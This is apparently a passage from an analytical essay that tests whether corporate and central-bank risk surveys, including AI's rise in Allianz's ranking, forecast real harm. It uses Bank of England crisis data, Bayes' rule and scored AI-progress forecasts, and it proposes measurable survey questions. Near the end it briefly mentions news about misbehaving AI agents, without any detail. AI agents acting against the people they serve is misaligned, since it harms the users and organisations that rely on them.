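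Risk rankings are hard to check against actual losses because insurers seldom publish losses under the headings they use in their surveys. By November 2026, AI was outside the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims, so the 2025 ranking, which placed it tenth, was closer to the claims than the 2026 ranking, which placed it second. This is only a partial check, because it covers one risk at one insurer and leaves out uninsured losses.

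The second method treats a large jump as an alarm. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful events that an alarm preceded, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of quiet periods that had an alarm. Researchers have run a loosely similar test on company text, and companies with high cyber risk scores later suffered more attacks. Testing a survey this way requires a long, regular series of answers, which the Bank of England has.

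### The Bank of England's probability question

Twice a year the Bank of England asks firms how likely a "high impact event" in the UK financial system is over the next 12 months. Firms answer on a five-point scale from very low to very high, and the questionnaire does not define the event. The Bank publishes the answers without checking those from earlier rounds against what happened.

A test therefore needs its own definition. A narrow definition counts only the times the Bank bought government bonds to calm a disorderly market. The Bank did this in March 2020, when investors rushed for cash at the start of the pandemic, and in September 2022, when pension funds had to sell bonds after the government announced large tax cuts. This definition excludes bonds the Bank bought only to support the economy.

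The test covers 25 rounds between late 2010 and late 2024. It leaves out autumn 2021 because the 12-month period after that round ended at about the time of the 2022 crisis. Four rounds had a crisis in the following year, both in 2019 and both in 2022, assuming that the second 2022 round closed before the end of September. The share of firms calling the probability high or very high ranged from 3% in early 2014 to 73% in autumn 2019, the survey's highest reading.

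| Share of firms that counts as an alarm | Alarms among the 4 rounds before a crisis | Alarms among the 21 other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 4 | 7 |
| 50% or more | 3 | 4 |
| 60% or more | 2 | 1 |

With the alarm set at 50%, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 19%. A crisis followed three of the seven alarms and only one of the 18 calmer rounds. This is better than one might expect from a question that doesn't define an event. But there were only two crises, and if alarms and crises were unrelated, the last rounds before both crises would still have been alarms about one time in 14. The thresholds were also chosen after the results were known, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is.

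The firms were right about the danger in 2019 but wrong about its source. In that autumn's survey, 96% of them named UK political risk and 79% put it first, mostly because of Brexit. None of the Bank of England's 22 categories covered a pandemic. The firms were partly right in 2022, when inflation was the most common first choice and rising interest rates contributed to the pension funds' trouble. But only 5% named monetary and fiscal policy, the category closest to the trigger.

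The most sudden alarm came in 2018, when the share of respondents expecting a high-impact event rose from 24% to 67% between the year's two survey rounds, according to the Bank of England. Britain was due to leave the EU the following March, and many firms feared it would leave without a deal. The government postponed the departure and the alarm proved false, but it is unclear whether the forecast was mistaken or politicians avoided a disaster. The year 2000 repairs are ambiguous in the same way.

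The result also depends on how an event is defined, so two careful testers could reach different conclusions from the same answers. A wider definition could include the June 2016 vote to leave the EU and the bank failures of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and UBS took over Credit Suisse. Seven rounds would then have preceded an event, with alarms in five of them, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 19% to 11%.

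The list of named risks looks worse as a forecast than the general question about how probable a high-impact event is. According to the Bank of England, only 6% of firms named the failure or distress of a financial institution in the two rounds before the 2023 bank failures, assuming the second took place in January and February. In the next two rounds, 14% and then 17% did. Firms seem to have sensed that the system was fragile without knowing where it would break. If that pattern holds more widely, AI's rise on the Bank's list is weaker evidence about AI than a rise in the share calling a high-impact event probable would be about the system. In early 2026, 23% of firms called such an event probable in the short term, compared with 24% two years earlier, although the share naming AI had more than doubled.

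Even the general answers are not always consistent. In September 2016, 55% of firms thought the short-term probability had risen over the past six months and only 9% thought it had fallen, but the share calling it high or very high had dropped from 56% to 43% since the previous round. The Bank of England said such contradictions were not unusual and suggested that a larger sample or greater uncertainty might explain this one. A forecaster who had to give a percentage each time would notice the conflict.

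### How far a jump should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a jump in a ranking should raise the estimated chance of harm. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the risks on a list will cause serious harm in the next few years. Suppose also that rankings jump for 40% of those risks and 20% of the others, so a jump is twice as likely for a risk that will cause serious harm as for one that won't.

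Suppose that 10 of 100 risks will cause harm, and that 4 of those 10 jump in the rankings, as do 18 of the other 90. Then 4 of the 22 jumps come before harm, so the chance of harm after a jump is about 18%, compared with 10% across all the risks. A jump should nearly double a reader's concern, but harm is still unlikely.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal, as the next table shows. The starting chance stays at 10% and the hit rate at 40%.

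| Share of harmless risks that jump | Chance of harm after a jump |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% |

When harmless risks jump in the rankings as often as harmful ones, a jump gives no information and the chance of harm stays at 10%. When harmless risks jump more often, a jump slightly lowers that chance. News coverage, a new label on the questionnaire or a wave of legal advice would all increase the false-alarm rate, so the cause of a jump matters to anyone using it as a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes before the thing it predicts.

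AI rose in several surveys, but how much this strengthens the case depends on whether the jumps were independent. If three were, and each was twice as likely before harm as otherwise, the chance of harm would rise from 10% to 47%. If all three groups of respondents had read the same headlines, the second and third jumps would add almost nothing, and the figure would stay near 18%. AI probably falls between these cases, since the respondents work in different professions but get much of the same news.

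No one yet knows the real numbers. The Bank's general question had a hit rate about four times its false-alarm rate, but that result is based on two crises and concerns a different question. Among individual risks, serious losses followed the rise of cyber risk in the rankings but not the alarm over the year 2000 computer problem, and pandemics rose sharply in the rankings only after the harm had begun.

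### Forecasts that someone has scored

Forecasting tournaments provide information that rankings leave out. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic and existential risks. Some were subject experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The tournament had four stages of deliberation, and participants could revise their forecasts after hearing other people's reasons.

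Such a tournament covers harm directly, as a risk ranking does, but adds probabilities and dates. Many of the dates are decades away, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked much sooner, and researchers have already checked some of them.

Short-range forecasts did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for several benchmarks with the scores that AI systems reached. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Of these three tests, Cybench is most closely related to the AI-assisted attacks that executives fear.

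Forecasts that looked further ahead were mostly too cautious. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
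|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

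The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI agents. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where lower is better and a 50% guess would have scored 0.25.

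Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress than most of his fellow panellists, yet he expected a lower FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 than Epoch AI's median forecaster expected a year earlier. Similarly, AI's place in a risk ranking can shift because the respondents change from one edition to the next.

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its harm. A better score on a mathematics test causes no loss until companies use the system for something important and it fails, or until criminals use it. Better AI can also reduce losses, for example by finding security holes before attackers do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. An executive who ranked AI tenth in 2024 may have badly misjudged the technology and still been right about the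 following year's claims.

But most forecasters underestimated AI, which weakens the argument that executives rank AI high among their risks today because of hype. The possibility that harm will also arrive sooner than expected therefore deserves some weight.

### What rankings predict better than harm

Rankings are better suited to predicting what institutions will do than what harm will occur, because respondents help decide what their institutions do. A risk manager has little influence over criminals but can ask for a larger security budget. Most Allianz respondents who named cyber incidents expected to invest in preventing them. Concern about the year 2000 problem came with heavy spending, but very little of the expected damage occurred.

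Demand for insurance also followed concern about cyber risk, and the market grew to billions of dollars after cyber had climbed the rankings. Companies have told the Geneva Association that they want cover for AI risks, but it is too early to say how many will pay for it.

Regulators also act on concerns that appear in surveys. The Bank of England says its survey complements the other information it uses to identify risks to the whole system. In July 2026, three months after publishing the round in which 32% of firms named AI, the Bank warned that AI was a growing source of risk, citing market exuberance, corporate debt and cyber threats (The News International, *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability*, 2026). By October it was considering a stress test, a simulation of how firms would cope with a severe shock, to measure AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims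 Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

The survey may not have caused either step. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already warned in October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched, and firms answering in January and February could have been repeating its concern. A survey can be a good predictor of regulation without influencing it if firms and officials are watching the same markets.

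Many large American companies warned investors about AI in their filings before it rose in Allianz's ranking. The filings might therefore have been more useful for predicting AI's place in the ranking than the ranking was for predicting the filings.

### Questions that would produce forecasts

Organisers could keep their rankings and add one or two questions that someone can score. The right-hand column suggests wording.

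| Survey | Present question, in brief | A version that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Which risks are most important for your industry? | What is the chance, in per cent, that an AI failure will cost your company more than $1 million in 2027? |
| World Economic Forum | Which risk is most likely to cause a material global crisis this year? | What is the chance that an AI incident will cause at least $10 billion of damage by the end of 2027? |
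| Bank of England | How probable is a high-impact event in the next 12 months? | What is the chance that the Bank will buy bonds to calm a market in the next 12 months? |

Global crises are too rare to score forecasts against, but rarity is less of a problem for losses at single companies. If 3,000 companies each had a 1% chance a year of a large AI loss, about 30 would have one each year. After two or three years, the organisers could see whether the companies that gave higher probabilities had more losses. They would need to contact the same respondents again and ask whether a loss had occurred, and some would refuse to say.

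A question about a precise event, such as a $1 million loss, gives respondents no way to record a worry that AI will slowly erode trust in a company. Surveys should therefore keep the ranking and ask the scored questions alongside it.

Other changes would cost little:

- Tell respondents whether to judge the risk before or after their own precautions.
- Ask how much each company uses AI, and for what.
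- When a label changes, show the old one to half of the respondents for a year.
- Publish the shares, the number of respondents and the fieldwork dates for every risk.
- Print last year's forecasts next to what happened.

Publication errors can mislead as much as badly designed questions. The Bank of England's survey for the second half of 2025 reports that 2% of firms thought the short-term probability had increased and 39% thought it had decreased. The next edition swaps the two figures. Anyone testing the survey with the earlier edition would have mistaken growing worry for relief.

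### A test for January 2027

The World Economic Forum published its 2026 edition on 14 January, and Allianz published its ranking the same month, so the next editions are due in January 2027. They can test the explanations for AI's rise if the predictions are recorded beforehand.

A change of less than two or three points in an Allianz survey share could be sampling noise. If about 3,300 people answer the survey again, the difference between the two years' shares will have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a new share between 30% and 34% should count as no change.

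| Result for AI in the Allianz survey | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| 35% or more, with the largest rises in industries that use AI most | Growing hazard, or good foresight |
| 35% or more, with similar rises in every industry | News coverage |
| A fall in the European Union but not elsewhere, following the proposed delay to parts of the AI Act | Regulation |
| 29% or less in most industries and regions | Fading attention |

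If Allianz keeps the label "Artificial intelligence", new wording cannot explain a further rise. AI could fall because some respondents named another risk instead, such as political violence in response to the Middle East war. A fall should therefore count as fading attention to AI only if it is clearly larger than the falls of other risks with a similar share.

The most useful figure from the Forum will be the share of respondents naming AI as the most likely cause of a global crisis in the coming year. It was 4% last time, and with about 1,300 respondents, a rise to 6% or more would be hard to attribute to chance. AI's two-year ranking, which was 30th of 33, should also rise if respondents now see the harm as near. If the Forum again closed its survey in late September, its respondents answered before much of the news about misbehaving AI agents. Allianz's respondents answered after it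 if they were surveyed in October and November. A jump at Allianz alone would fit the explanation that news drives these shifts, although the two surveys also ask different people different questions.

These comparisons are between opinions, so testing the 2026 rankings as forecasts requires comparing them with what happened in 2026. No AI incident reported by early December came close to harming a significant share of the world's output or population, as the Forum's question specified, so the 4% who chose AI look to have been wrong about the year. Allianz's 2026 ranking passes the test if it matches the order of its 2026 losses better than its 2025 ranking and its 2025 losses do. Allianz could check this in 2027 by publishing its claims under the same headings as its survey, and could repeat the check in later years for respondents who meant that the losses would take longer to arrive.
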